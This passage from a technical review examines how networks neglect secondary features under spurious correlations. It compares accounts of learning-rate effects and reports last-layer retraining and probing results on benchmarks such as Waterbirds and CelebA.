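Puli and colleagues explain the effect of large learning rates in nearly the opposite way. They argue that large learning rates and strong weight decay help by keeping margins small, which prevents saturation. On CelebA, where they trained with Adam, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on these two settings. A run with a lower learning rate and less weight decay than the best run scored about 20 points lower, and its loss stayed higher on exceptions than on ordinary images. But the two runs differed in both settings,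 so we can't tell from them which setting mattered.

The two explanations may describe different stages of training. Rapid logit growth could first expose the network's errors on exceptions, and weight decay could later keep the margins small. They may also apply to different training methods, since Barsbey and colleagues mostly trained without weight decay until the network fitted all the data, while Puli and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from 20 passes. Recording the margins of both groups while changing only the learning rate would help decide between them.

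These results also affect the comparison between Adam and SGD. On CelebA, the two optimisers differ by only 0.6 points, while Puli and colleagues found a 20-point range with Adam alone. *The Rich and the Simple* reports a larger gap on images with a digit above a car or truck, where the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 reached a worst-group accuracy of 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. The SGD learning rate was 0.001, the lowest that Barsbey and colleagues tested on a ten-class version of the same task, so a larger one might have closed part of the gap.

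### What retraining the last layer recovers

If a dominant feature had cut off all the gradient to a secondary one, the network should contain little useful information about the secondary feature. Retraining only the last layer tests this prediction because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues used a group-balanced part of the validation set for this. They trained ten logistic regressions on different balanced samples, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged the results. The table compares worst-group accuracy before retraining, after retraining, and with Group DRO.

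| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new output layer was therefore enough to match a method that trains every layer to avoid the shortcut, so the earlier layers must already have represented the neglected features well. In the same year, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained output layers to compare the features from ordinary and group-robust training in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. According to Kirichenko and colleagues' summary of the result, the features from ordinary training were highly competitive across several tasks.

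LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) later found, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, that the method can work surprisingly well without group labels. Roder and Schweighofer's 2026 Waterbirds experiments confirm that retraining still helps.

A network can represent the bird even when the training data contain no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. It scored only 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its logits were also close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The network could recognise the bird, but the background often outweighed the bird.

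This rules out the strongest form of the starvation claim for these networks, that they retain no usable information about a neglected feature. But it does not show that they learned the feature from cross-entropy training, because all four benchmarks used pretrained networks, which may have recognised birds, hair colour or relevant words from the start. The best evidence from networks without pretraining is the earlier decoding result for images that combine two digits, or a digit and an item of clothing.

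A feature can also receive a useful amount of gradient before saturation. A linear probe can decode a faintly represented feature by giving its representation a large weight.

Last-layer retraining can still work if starvation takes a weaker form, in which the network represents the feature but gives it too little weight in the output. This is the only form possible in the kernel regime, where the features never change. The main theory in *Gradient Starvation* assumes that regime, so it predicts that retraining on suitable data can recover a neglected feature.

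But the success of retraining cannot show that saturation caused the poor output weights. Balanced data remove the correlation between the shortcut and the label, which would correct the weights whatever their cause. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining on held-out data works much better than reusing the training data. Memorisation would explain this, because a new output layer has few errors to correct if the network has already memorised the exceptions in its training set.

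### Where probes find features missing

Some features are much harder to recover. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this with images whose texture conflicts with their shape, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ImageNet network classified 21.4% of these images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The original network contained some unused information about shape, but much less than a network trained to rely on it.

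Results are less consistent for the images with a digit above a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues found that decoding almost matched the best possible accuracy when the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images. *The Rich and the Simple* reports much lower accuracy on the same kind of test. The table shows worst-group accuracy after decoding the vehicle, for networks trained from scratch.

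| Network | Agreement of digit with label | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 99% | 47.6% | 69.1% |

In the worst case, decoding was no better than guessing. The two papers used different networks and training settings, so whether a probe finds the feature evidently depends on more than the data and the loss. Both columns come from networks trained with cross-entropy, so the loss alone did not prevent them from learning the vehicles. The optimiser, or the learning rate chosen for it, changed the representation as well as the output weights.

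A network can also miss a feature without saturation. In the formula from Springer and colleagues, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers for the hard feature is the gradient weight times v_hard, the feature's output weight. If v_hard stays small, the network learns the feature slowly even when every example has its full gradient weight. A small output weight can therefore keep the representation poor, which in turn keeps the output weight small, as in the simplified deep model of George and colleagues, which uses the squared loss.

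Decoding from the last hidden layer can also underestimate what a network has learned. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers, and retrains the classifier on features selected from all layers. A feature missing from the last hidden layer may have been learned in an earlier one, so its absence is not evidence that it never received a gradient.
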